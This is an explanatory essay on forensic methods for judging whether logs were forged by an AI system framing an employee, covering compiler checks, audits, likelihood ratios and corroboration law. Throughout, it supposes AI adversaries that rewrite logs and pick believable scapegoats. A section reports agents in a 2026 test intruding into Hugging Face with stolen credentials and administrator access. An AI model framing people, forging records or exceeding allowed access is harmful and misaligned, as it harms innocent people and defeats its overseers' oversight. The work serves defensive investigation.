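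The method assumes that neither T nor the machines used for the check contain a back door that affects this compilation in the same way as the one in A. T doesn't have to be trustworthy in other respects, and it can be very slow. As the blog post points out, the checker doesn't need to know which compiler is suspect, since a match means that either both are clean or both have the same back door.

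A mismatch may have an innocent cause. Two copies of the corrupted compiler in the blog post differed by a few bytes because each binary contained the name of its source file. The checker has to control details such as file names, dates and settings before a mismatch is evidence of tampering.

Wheeler suggests several ways to make the assumption more plausible. T can come from unrelated developers, run on a different kind of processor, or be much older than A. An old copy should come from protected original discs, because an attacker could have altered one on the internet. Age could be particularly useful here, because a compiler on a disc from 1998 can't contain a back door that an AI system wrote in 2026. The developers of two modern compilers may use the same AI coding model, which could put the same back door in both.

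One objection is that separately written programs often fail together. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that when one program failed on an input, others written to the same specification were more likely to fail on it too. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), argues that nobody writes a self-reproducing back door by accident, let alone the same one twice. That is a good answer for accidental errors, but it doesn't cover an adversary that deliberately corrupts both compilers. The dissertation also reports that diverse double-compiling worked on GCC, a widely used compiler, and exposed a compiler that had been corrupted for the test.

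A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source for back doors. It also doesn't show where T came from. The GNU Mes project tries to reduce that problem by building a whole system from source, starting with a tiny binary. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"*, puts the starting binary at 181 bytes on ordinary PC processors, but does not yet claim to have fully solved the problem. According to Foxboron (2024), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, people building the Mes compiler on three versions of Linux all got the same binary.

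The engineer's expert probably doesn't need to go that far. A program that recomputes a hash chain is short, so the expert can have somebody write a new one. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) defends trust in election-auditing software on similar grounds, because anybody who doubts the software can rewrite it if its purpose and inputs are public. A new program is also harder to attack. Thompson's code looked for a particular line in the login program, and an adversary can't know in advance what an unwritten program will look like. The adversary could still corrupt something the new program relies on, such as a standard hash function, so the expert should run the program on unrelated machines.

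### An order of work

An honest checker is useful only if there is a trustworthy hash to check against. If the adversary may control almost everything on the company's network, and may also imitate people on the phone, investigators could work in this order:

1. Preserve the originals and cut their connections. Somebody walks to the machines, photographs them and unplugs the network cables. Switching a machine off loses whatever is in its memory, while leaving it on gives a hostile program time to delete things, so the company should decide beforehand which risk it prefers for each machine. The investigators then remove the disks, seal them in bags, sign across the seals and list them on paper.
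2. Meet in person, without phones or laptops. At least one person in the room should already know each of the others by sight. If the group needs somebody from the cloud provider, it should send a person to an office that one of them has visited before, because the adversary could have changed an address or a name in an online directory.
3. Obtain clean machines from unrelated sources. One might be a new computer that somebody buys in person from a shop picked that morning, and another an old one with a different processor that has been in a cupboard since before the incident. Wheeler advises rebuilding such machines from trustworthy discs, keeping them off external networks and running nothing on them except the test.
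4. Recover the anchors kept offline. An anchor might be a printed root in a lawyer's safe or in a newspaper that a library holds. Two people should go, and each should copy it out separately.
5. Compare the anchors with the live logs. The investigators copy the log from the sealed disks to both clean machines, recompute the root on each, and compare the results with the paper by eye. A 32-byte root is 64 characters long, so this takes a minute or two.

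If both machines produce the root on the paper, nobody has changed the entries it covers. If neither does, somebody may have altered the log, or the investigators may have the wrong root or an incomplete copy. If only one does, they need a third machine. A corrupted machine could display the original root for an altered log, because the adversary may still have that root from when the company lodged it. Corrupting two unrelated machines to give the same false answer would be much harder.

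The work is also disruptive. Unplugging a company's main servers could cost a lot of money, and an adversary might provoke false alarms until managers became reluctant to unplug them again.

### Software independence

Election researchers have faced a similar problem with voting machines that store votes only in their own memory, leaving no second record to expose faulty or malicious software. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the result. Version 2.0 of the US voting-system guidelines, adopted in 2021, includes this principle.

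A paper trail is the usual way to pass this test. The machine prints the voter's choices, the voter checks them, and the paper goes into a box. Faulty software could still produce the wrong total, but a recount of the paper could reveal the error.

The same test works for accusations. An undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in who is blamed. The case against the engineer fails this test if it consists only of server logs, badge records and network summaries, because all of these come from software and a level 4 adversary might change them together.

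A second log from another supplier would not be enough. American officials had considered accepting two electronic records of each vote if different vendors made the systems that stored them. Rivest and Wack recommended dropping this option because it would be hard to enforce and both records would still depend on software.

Jamroga and colleagues found that the original definition, read literally, allows a system that rejects every election result, because such a system never accepts a false one. A company could likewise make its accusations software-independent by dismissing all of them as possible forgeries, but this would be useless. The test therefore needs a limit on false alarms. They also point out that a system passes only relative to particular checks, which must be affordable and legal, so a paper record doesn't help the engineer if her expert isn't allowed to examine it.

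Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong result without holding the election again, which they can do if the law lets them count the paper instead. The company would find it harder to correct its log, because a paper record might show that the entry naming the engineer is false without showing who copied the weights. That could be enough to clear her, but the company would still have to find the thief.

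Voting also has the advantage that each voter knows what the printout should show and is there when the machine prints it. Nobody was beside the file server at 02:16, and a printer attached to it would have printed whatever the server sent, true or false. However, Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely look at the printout and are unlikely to notice an altered vote.

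Paper records work best for things people do themselves. The company could require two people to sign a form by hand, in each other's presence, before any weights leave the building. If the log showed an approved transfer but there was no matching form, something would be wrong with the log or the transfer. But a thief would not fill in the form, so its absence would not show who the thief was.

### Checking a sample against paper

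Officials rarely need to count every paper ballot. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* describes a recount in stages, in which officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full count would confirm the result. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit, set in advance, is the greatest chance that the audit will miss a wrong result.

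An investigator can use a simpler version to find out whether somebody has rewritten much of a log. Suppose that the company has printed a year of sensitive actions, a million entries in all, and that somebody later altered 1% of them in the electronic log. The chance that a randomly chosen entry is unaltered is 0.99, so the chance that n of them are all unaltered is about 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration, this must be no more than 0.05:

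n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The investigator therefore has to check 299 entries. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest give a rule of thumb that is easier to remember, which is to check enough items to expect three bad ones. Here that means 300. The size of the log hardly matters if the altered share stays the same.

However, somebody who wants to frame the engineer doesn't need to alter 1% of the log. The formula that Aslam and colleagues recommend gives these sample sizes for a log of a million entries:

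| Entries altered | Entries to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 |
| 1,000 | about 2,990 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

If only one of the 950,000 entries has been altered, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. At one minute per entry, checking the sample takes about five hours, while checking every entry would take one person around eight years of full-time work.

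Investigators should therefore check every entry that the accusation relies on, such as the login, the start of the copy and the end of the session, along with everything else the server logged that night. That might be a few hundred entries. The random sample is still useful as a separate check because it can reveal widespread alterations, which would cast doubt on the whole log.

Checking digital log entries against the printed log also misses deletions, because a deleted entry can't be selected for checking. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) proposes an election audit that starts with a randomly chosen paper ballot and then looks up its electronic record. Investigators could similarly choose random entries from the printed log and look for them in the digital one. They also need a reliable count of the printed pages. According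 to the same paper, some election audits lose their guarantee if the list of ballots per batch is wrong by a fraction similar to the margin of victory.

The draw should not depend on a suspect computer, which could keep the altered entries out of the sample. Rolling six ten-sided dice gives a number from 0 to 999,999.

Records can differ even when no one has tampered with them. Aslam and colleagues cite a study of New Hampshire elections in which machine counts and hand recounts typically differed by 0.5% to 1%. A printed log should match more closely, but paper jams and reprinted pages will produce some differences. Investigators should agree before they start which differences would count as alterations.

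### Physical traces

An adversary that exists only as software can't change a sheet of paper in a locked drawer, but it can get people to produce misleading physical evidence. If it controls the company's ordering system, it could buy a portable drive in the engineer's name and have it delivered to her desk. The drive and the receipt would both be real. Investigators therefore need to know how an object got where it was, preferably from somebody who handled it.

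Seals help with this if people check them properly. Jamroga and colleagues describe an election procedure in which officials compare the seal on each ballot box with a photograph taken at the polling place. If somebody has disturbed the seal, the officials interview everyone who had custody of the box, examine every ballot for signs of forgery, and compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures in the register. The company could treat the engineer's laptop in much the same way, using a printed photograph because the adversary might replace a digital one.

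Physical evidence of where the engineer was may not establish whether she made the copy. If friends were with her at a party at 02:16, she was not typing at her desk, but she could have scheduled the copy the afternoon before. If a guard saw her working late, an agent could have been using her session then. Such evidence can still show that a record is false. If the badge log places her in the building while she was at the party, either somebody else used her badge or the log is wrong.

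### What people remember

Human witnesses are useful at level 5 because they can know things that never passed through a computer. A technician may remember replacing a memory module, or a colleague may remember that the engineer complained in February about an agent acting on its own.

But an adversary can influence people too. It could pay a witness if it controls a company account, or spend months persuading a colleague that the engineer was disloyal. It could also show people false information. Someone who believes it will repeat it sincerely, so an interviewer who is good at spotting liars will not notice anything wrong.

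Confessions can also be false. An innocent engineer who thinks she can't disprove the logs might plead guilty to a lesser charge, as many sub-postmasters did in the British Post Office Horizon cases.

The number of witnesses can also be misleading. Suppose six colleagues say the engineer had been copying files at night. Four read it in a security alert, and the other two heard it from those four. The investigators have one source, the alert, and it is digital. A cleaner who saw her carry a drive out of the building would be a second source, as long as the cleaner had not already heard the story.

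For each claim, the interviewer should ask how the witness knows, and keep asking until the answer is something the witness saw or heard directly. Interviews are best held separately, in person and as early as possible, before witnesses have seen or discussed the logs, because people can come to remember things they only heard about later. Handwritten notes, signed by the witness on the day, make it harder for anyone to change the account afterwards.

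Meeting in person shows who is speaking and stops anyone from altering the words on the way, but it doesn't guarantee that what people say is true. If everyone in the room read the same false alert that morning, they may agree with one another and become more confident in it.

### What has to exist beforehand

Most of this work depends on things that a company can't create after an incident:

- **Offline anchors.** Somebody prints the log's root and the number of entries at regular intervals, and a person outside the company keeps the sheets.
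- **Clean equipment.** The company keeps at least two unrelated computers in sealed bags, with their original installation discs and a printed copy of the hash-checking program, which is short enough to type in by hand.
- **A paper contact list.** This names people who already know one another by sight, and gives a place to meet if they can't trust the phones.
- **Authority to act.** The person who unplugs the servers needs written permission in advance, since a level 5 adversary could forge an order to stop.

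None of these preparations is expensive, but they deteriorate over time. Old discs fail, people leave and the batteries in sealed computers go flat. A yearly rehearsal would reveal most of these problems and show whether people still know where the lawyer's safe is.

If the company kept no offline record, investigators can look for accidental ones. Somebody may have a switched-off laptop with an old copy of the log, a forgotten backup tape, a write-once disc or a printout from a meeting. Any of these could show what an entry said on a certain date.

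If investigators find nothing, clean machines and trustworthy compilers won't help, because they can only perform correct calculations on records that the adversary may have written. A level 4 or 5 adversary could have left the same files whether or not the engineer copied the weights, so further analysis of those files can't show whether he or she did. Witnesses might still help, if any of them saw something relevant. Jamroga and colleagues describe a standard under which election officials must either produce convincing public evidence that they found the right winner or admit that they can't. A company with no offline records and no first-hand witnesses would likewise have to admit that it can't show who copied its weights.

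## Weighing several pieces of evidence together

Even after a thorough search, the engineer's company may have only a few log entries, a network record and a colleague's recollection. If none of these is conclusive alone, somebody has to judge how much they prove together. Counting them is a poor method, because three logs that someone could rewrite with the same stolen password may prove little more than one log would.

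### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Let G be the explanation that the engineer is guilty, and F the explanation that an AI system framed her. For a piece of evidence E, the ratio is:

LR = P(E | G) / P(E | F)

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of finding the evidence if the accused is guilty by the probability of finding it if she was framed. Suppose a log would name her with probability 0.95 if she is guilty and 0.01 if she was framed. The ratio is then 95. A ratio of 1 would mean the log didn't help either way, and a ratio below 1 would favour her.

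The ratio is not the probability that she is guilty. To get that, the company has to start with the odds it would have given before seeing the log:

odds after = odds before × LR

If guilt and framing seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds of guilt become 95 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. If framing had seemed a hundred times more likely than guilt, the odds become 0.95 to 1, or about 49%. So a manager makes a serious mistake by reading "a 1% chance of this log entry if she was framed" as "a 1% chance that she was framed."

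Expert witnesses in the UK who use this method report the ratio as a number or as a phrase from a fixed scale, according to the University of Dundee's *Uncertainty in scientific evidence*.

### Three logs and one credential

Suppose the logs from the company's file server, login system and network gateway all name the engineer. Each log would name her with probability 0.95 if she is guilty, and with probability 0.01 if she was framed by an adversary that could not write to that log. All the numbers in this example are invented.

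The simplest way to combine the logs is to treat them as independent. This means that, once we assume either guilt or framing, learning that one log names her doesn't change the chance that the others do. The ratios can then be multiplied:

95 × 95 × 95 = 857,375

With even odds beforehand, this leaves about one chance in 857,000 that she is innocent.

Now suppose that one administrator's credential can rewrite all three logs, and that a framing adversary holds it with probability 0.3. An adversary that holds it makes all three logs name her. The probability that they all name her if she was framed is:

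0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.3000007

The probability that all three logs name her if she is guilty is 0.95³, or about 0.857, so the ratio is only about 2.9. Even if all three were certain to name a guilty engineer, the ratio would be only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The calculations below use 3.3, the figure more favorable to the company. With even odds beforehand, the probability of guilt is 77%, leaving a 23% chance that she is innocent. A fourth log under the same credential could not raise the ratio above 3.3.

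Evidence from elsewhere helps much more. Suppose a colleague says in a face-to-face interview that the engineer asked her in February how to move large files without setting off an alert. Suppose also that the chance of hearing this is 0.4 if the engineer is guilty and 0.02 if she was framed, so the ratio is 20. The combined ratio is then about 67, and the probability of guilt rises to about 98.5%.

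The chance that the adversary held the credential has a large effect on the result:

| Chance that a framing adversary held the credential | Ratio from the three logs | Probability of guilt from the logs alone | With the colleague's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 53% | 95.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 77% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 99.95% |

By contrast, if each log were ten times as likely to name an innocent person by mistake (0.1 instead of 0.01), the ratio would still be about 3.3. This is a problem for the company, because it can measure its logs' error rate but can only guess the chance that an adversary held the credential. To claim a ratio of 857,000, it would have to put that chance well below one in a million, since even a chance of one in a million would halve the ratio.

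The 0.3 also has to cover every other way of making all three logs name her at once, such as using her access token.

Separate credentials would help somewhat. If the third log had its own credential, and the adversary also had a 0.3 probability of holding that one whether or not it held the first, the ratio would rise to about 11. In practice, an adversary that has stolen one administrator's credential probably has a better chance of stealing the next.

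The colleague's account is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the adversary arranged it, perhaps by sending the colleague a message that seemed to come from the engineer. The likelihood ratio for her account then falls from 20 to about 3.4, and the probability of guilt falls from 98.5% to about 92%. The interviewer should therefore find out whether she and the engineer spoke in person.

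### The odds beforehand

The company could object that starting from even odds is far too generous to the engineer. Employees do steal trade secrets, while nobody has documented an AI system framing a colleague. If the company puts the odds of guilt at 1,000 to 1 before looking at the logs, the three logs raise them to about 3,300 to 1.

This objection is reasonable, but the right starting odds are hard to know because companies would record successful framings as ordinary thefts. The odds should also reflect the particular case. Framing would be more plausible than it is for employees in general if an AI agent worked under the engineer's account and had recently ignored instructions.

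Starting at 1,000 to 1 also makes the quality of the logs almost irrelevant. Even if an adversary almost certainly held the credential, the company would conclude she was guilty, and it would have concluded the same about anyone else named in the logs.

The calculation also leaves out other explanations. Suppose another employee may have used her account, and this seemed as likely beforehand as guilt or framing. Her name would appear in the logs in that case too, so they don't make guilt more likely than this explanation. Her probability of guilt would then be 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 1), or about 43%.

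### Programs that fail together

Multiplying the three ratios is the dangerous step in the example. Software engineers once hoped to make a similar calculation about programs. If several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer, the result should be extremely reliable, as long as the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals came from a threatening missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases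 and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

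One pair of programs shows how misleading separate failure rates can be. A University of Virginia program failed on 0.23% of all the cases. A University of California, Irvine, program failed on 97 cases, and the Virginia program also failed on 94 of them. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an expected rate of less than one joint failure in a million cases.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in people's understanding. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Experience didn't prevent these mistakes. The student who had done the most professional work on similar systems wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

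Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this problem, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They didn't claim that using several programs was useless. According to figures they published later, a majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for an average single program. Using separate versions reduced failures, but by much less than multiplying the individual failure rates would suggest.

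The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had championed the method, and from some of his former students. They blamed the "casual programming process" of the students who wrote the programs, and thought a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that their own experiments had produced different results.

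Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, that the critics' experiments had not tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same case because of faults that look unrelated. Where failure rates were available, the critics' programs had also failed more often than the students'. The reply's most persuasive evidence is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, repeated the test with 20 other programs and also rejected independence. This is one side's account, but a repeated result is hard to attribute to careless students.

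Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't show that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to observe. The engineer's company would have the same difficulty confirming that its logs were wrong together only once in a million framings.

The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. If one model writes the software for all three of the company's logs, the same mistake may appear in each.

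The students were trying to get the right answer, whereas an adversary would look for a fault or credential that the logs share. The company should therefore expect its logs to be less independent than the students' programs were.

### A scale for digital evidence

Investigators often lack the numbers to calculate a likelihood ratio. In *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, the forensic scientist Eoghan Casey (2002) proposed a seven-level scale for describing how far investigators can rely on a digital record.

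| Level | Casey's description | In the engineer case |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | The badge log puts her in the office while friends were with her at a party |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because of missing entries or signs of tampering | The file server's log after it fails a consistency proof |
| C2 | A single source with no protection against tampering | The file server's ordinary log, with nothing to support it |
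| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies | A network recorder shows the transfer, but an hour later than the log does |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or unprotected but supported by independent sources | An entry that outside witnesses' signatures cover |
| C5 | Several independent and protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | That entry agrees with a network recorder and with records from the owner of the outside server |
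| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Nothing |

Casey considered C6 inconceivable in 2002 and included it in case such evidence became possible.

The company's three logs belong at C2, because one credential can rewrite all three. Their agreement doesn't qualify them for C4, which requires independent sources. If each log had outside witnesses and separate administrators, the set might reach C5.

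The levels can also change during an investigation. Casey puts a cryptographically signed log entry at C4, but lowers it to C1 if there is any sign that somebody has compromised the log.

The levels rate the reliability of the data, not of the conclusions drawn from them. Casey gives the example of police in California who traced an intrusion to a suspected hacker's home and searched it. The address in the records was correct, but the person they found there was innocent, and somebody else had broken into that person's computer. In the same way, a C5 record that the engineer's account copied the weights would not establish who had used the account.

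Investigators can sometimes answer that question with a second record. In a harassment case Casey describes, a login record seemed to show that the main suspect had been connected for more than five days, including when the offence took place. The system had failed to record his logout. A separate record of running programs showed none under his account at the time and pointed to another user.

The scale has two weaknesses for this kind of case. A record protected against later changes rates C4 even if it was false from the start, as Dai and colleagues' sealed records were. The scale also has no rule for combining levels, so it can't show how much a C2 log adds to a C4 one. Casey says it is unclear how the separate uncertainties in a log entry combine.

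Likelihood ratios can combine evidence even if the inputs are rough. In the 2025 slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey warns that digital evidence gives a false sense of certainty. He recommends asking how well the evidence fits each possible cause, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio makes.

### How the Hugging Face attack was traced

Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the July 2026 attack when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

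On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to its package store. OpenAI says nothing about the alert suggested a link to Hugging Face at first. The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials that its agents had kept in an account with an outside storage service.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own records contained the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes the news about the replaced credentials as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

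The matching credentials alone did not prove that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Two companies won't record the same long, random credential by chance, but two separate attackers might both find and use a leaked one. OpenAI's agents had found leaked Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where others could have found them too. OpenAI therefore reported only that the overlap made a shared incident possible.

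The other matches made coincidence much less likely. A login for the storage account was also public, so a stranger could have used it. But the stranger would have had to use it to attack Hugging Face in the same few days, with two of the same credentials, and leave OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's records.

Forgery was also difficult. One credential could change all three of the engineer's logs, but no ordinary administrator's credential could change both companies' records. Hugging Face's disclosure had not included the hostname, the storage account or any credentials, so nobody could have used it to make OpenAI's records match. Hugging Face had also replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked about them. A forger would have needed to plant consistent evidence at both companies before they compared their findings.

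OpenAI's willingness to accept the result adds some weight, since it had every reason to prefer another explanation.

However, the two sets of records were not completely independent. The agents had gained administrator access to parts of both companies' systems, the kind of access a forger would need. They had no apparent reason to plant evidence pointing to themselves, but another adversary with the same access could make one company look responsible for an attack on another.

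### A correction about third parties

The matching records showed where the attack had come from, but not who owned every machine the agents had used. One of these machines was an outside system that served as the base for the attack. On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who linked that system to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym test the agents were taking.

The system belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. According to Fortune (2026), the agents got in through an unsecured public connection the customer had set up, and Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

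Hugging Face published its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July and corrected what it said about third parties on 30 July. The revised summary, as Schneier on Security quoted it on 3 August, says that ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure were not involved in running OpenAI's test. It describes the outside system only as software for testing code, hosted by a user of another company's platform. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that an unknown third party had set up this software and labelled it CyberGym. The software also had a connection point that the project's own version lacks.

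The label was a real one on a real machine, but it pointed to the wrong owner. Nothing indicates that anybody chose it to mislead investigators. Two companies' records supported the link between the attack and OpenAI, but a label can't show who put it there. Investigators should weigh the evidence for each step separately, because strong evidence for one step can make the whole account look better supported than it is.

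### A suspect chosen to fit

An adversary can choose whom to frame. Suppose 200 employees at the company have access to the weights, and ten of them, including the engineer, often work at night and have recently complained about their pay. An investigator might estimate that half of all thieves fit this description but only 5% of innocent employees do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

That would be fair if the AI system had picked its victim at random. But if it read the company's messages and picked somebody because they fitted, the chance that a framed employee fits is close to 1. The ratio is then about 0.5, so her late nights and complaints slightly favour framing.

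The Turkish coup plans were believable partly because the army had a history of coups. An AI system could similarly compare every employee's calendar, messages and access rights to find the person it could most believably blame. One of OpenAI's agents has already chosen a stolen token because the account behind it looked well established.

Evidence against a suspect keeps its full weight if the AI system could not have known about it when it chose whom to blame. For instance, a bank in another country might have a record of the suspect opening an account in person the week after the theft. Investigators should therefore write down when each piece of evidence came into existence and which systems could have revealed it. A motive that anyone could find in the company's email should count for very little.

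### Missing logs

Suppose the file server's log has no entries between 02:10 and 02:20, and the engineer had no administrator access to the server. She probably couldn't have deleted the missing entries, but an AI system that controlled the server could have. The gap would then be slight evidence in her favour, even though a manager might take it as a sign that she covered her tracks.

If the gap is in the log on the engineer's laptop, either she or an AI agent on the laptop could have made it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An engineer who did delete the entries may therefore escape suspicion. But if a colleague saw her wiping the laptop, investigators can weigh the colleague's account as separate evidence.

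Gaps are also common without any tampering. Casey describes a university network whose traffic recorder captured 206,760 connections in 15 minutes one evening and lost another 179,520, almost half the total. It had lost none early that morning, when the network was quiet. A device had been limiting the recorder's traffic by mistake, which caused the losses. A large data theft could also make a network busy enough to lose records.

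Records can also go missing because investigators never collect them. In a 1995 murder case that Casey recounts, the suspect's alibi depended on when somebody had last changed the settings of a network device at his workplace. The device took its time from a computer that he controlled, so he could have faked the time, and investigators believed he had. The computer might have settled the question, but they had not collected it in their first search. Without it, nobody could confirm the alibi, and the court convicted him. Casey doesn't say whether he was innocent. An engineer whose employer wipes her laptop could also be left unable to prove her account.

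Finding no trace of another program is similarly weak evidence that there wasn't one. If the company's logs would have caught such a program only 20% of the time, the probability of finding nothing is 1 if there was no program and 0.8 if there was one, which gives a ratio of 1.25 in favor of no program. Searching the same logs again can't strengthen this evidence, but checking a record that was more likely to catch the program could.

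### Proven tampering

Suppose the engineer's expert proves that somebody altered the logs after the theft. All three logs fall to C1, and the company should stop relying on them. With even odds beforehand, the colleague's account alone would still give a 95% probability of guilt. The logs had raised that probability only to 98.5%, so losing them makes less difference than the company might expect.

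The kind of alteration matters too. If the transfer entry originally named backup-7 and was changed to name the engineer's account, whoever changed it probably wanted her to take the blame. She might have changed it herself to discredit the log, but that would be risky. If the chance of finding such a change is 0.01 when she is guilty and 0.2 when she was framed, the likelihood ratio is 1/20. That cancels out the colleague's account and brings the odds back to even.

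None of this shows that an AI system made the change. Another administrator may have done it to protect a friend, or a manager may have done it to keep the company from being held liable for its agent. Anyone with the credential could have altered the logs, including a thief who had bought it. To blame the AI system, investigators would need evidence that it was using the credential when the entry changed. They would have to test that evidence as carefully as the evidence against the engineer, because whoever changed the logs could also have planted it.

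## Rules that require corroboration before punishment

The engineer's employer may calculate that she is 77% or 98.5% likely to be guilty, but it cannot tell from either figure alone whether it may dismiss her. Some legal systems forbid certain punishments unless a second source supports the first, however convincing the first may be. The people who wrote these rules were worried about lying witnesses and false confessions rather than about a single credential that can rewrite three logs.

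### Second sources in older law

Scotland applies such a rule to crime in general. Scots law requires two sources of reliable and credible evidence that an offence took place, according to the *Statement on the Lord Advocate’s reference to the Court of Appeal* from COPFS, the country's prosecution service. Prosecutors also need a second source to show that the accused committed it.

Two recent Scottish rulings have changed what counts as a second source. Both concerned sexual offences, which often have no other witness. Under a 1997 case, a witness who saw the complainer's distress soon after an alleged rape could not corroborate that the act itself had taken place. Seven judges overturned that rule in *Lord Advocate’s Reference No. 1 of 2023* (Judiciary of Scotland, 2023). In October 2024, nine judges ruled that what a complainer tells somebody soon after the crime can also corroborate her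 evidence in court, even if she showed no distress. The Courier's *Judges agree rape corroboration changes* quotes the senior judge, Lord Carloway, as saying that such a statement can prove both the crime and who committed it.

The second source can therefore be a person repeating what the first source said. The court reasoned that the victim is still suffering the effects of the crime when she speaks, which gives her words a value of their own, according to COPFS's *Statement on Lord Advocate references to the Court of Appeal*. One of the nine judges warned that this effectively removes the need to corroborate the culprit's identity, Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences* reports. Since 1 January 2026, a conviction in Scotland has also required the votes of at least two-thirds of the 15 jurors, where a simple majority used to be enough, according to STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict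 abolished in all new trials*.

Neither ruling was about logs, but a prosecutor in Scotland could probably present the file server's log and the network gateway's log as two sources. The engineer's lawyer would then have to persuade the court that they count as one source because a single stolen credential could account for both.

The US Constitution has a much stricter rule for one crime, treason. A conviction requires the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court. Benjamin Franklin supported the requirement because he thought perjury was too easy to use against innocent people. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), FBI agents had watched Anthony Cramer drink and talk with two German saboteurs, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because what the agents saw did not show that he had helped the saboteurs.

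Two logs can't meet this test, because a log can't testify. Two administrators who read the logs afterward can't meet it either, because they didn't see the act. If this rule covered computer crime, courts could hardly ever convict anyone of it, because people rarely watch a computer copy a file.

American courts also refuse to convict on an out-of-court confession alone. Lawyers often trace this rule to the English case of John Perry, who said that he, his mother and his brother had murdered a missing man, William Harrison. All three were hanged in 1661, and Harrison came home alive the following year. The traditional rule requires some other evidence that a crime happened, but not evidence that the accused committed it. Federal courts follow *Opper v. United States* (1954), which instead requires substantial independent evidence that the confession is trustworthy.

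One log of the transfer would satisfy the traditional corroboration rule, and the engineer's confession would supply the rest of the proof. But she may have confessed only because her employer showed her the logs and she saw no way to disprove them, in which case the logs and the confession aren't independent evidence. The rule protects her even less if she pleads guilty. A federal judge must find a factual basis for the plea, and the logs could provide that too.

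### Machine records in American courts

To authenticate a record for an American jury under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what that side claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that evidence can describe the computer system that produced the record and show that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of coming to court. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, which the certifier usually checks by comparing hashes.

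In the engineer's case, one of her employer's administrators could sign both certificates. A matching hash would show that the prosecution's copy is the same as the company's file, but not that the file was true. Writing for the federal committee he chairs, Furman (2026) makes the related point in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers a record's authenticity but does not assure its reliability.

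The committee has spent three years considering whether AI needs its own rules. Its proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that amounts to an expert's opinion but is offered without an expert. The side offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the revised draft of May 2026, that side would ordinarily need an expert who can explain the system, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

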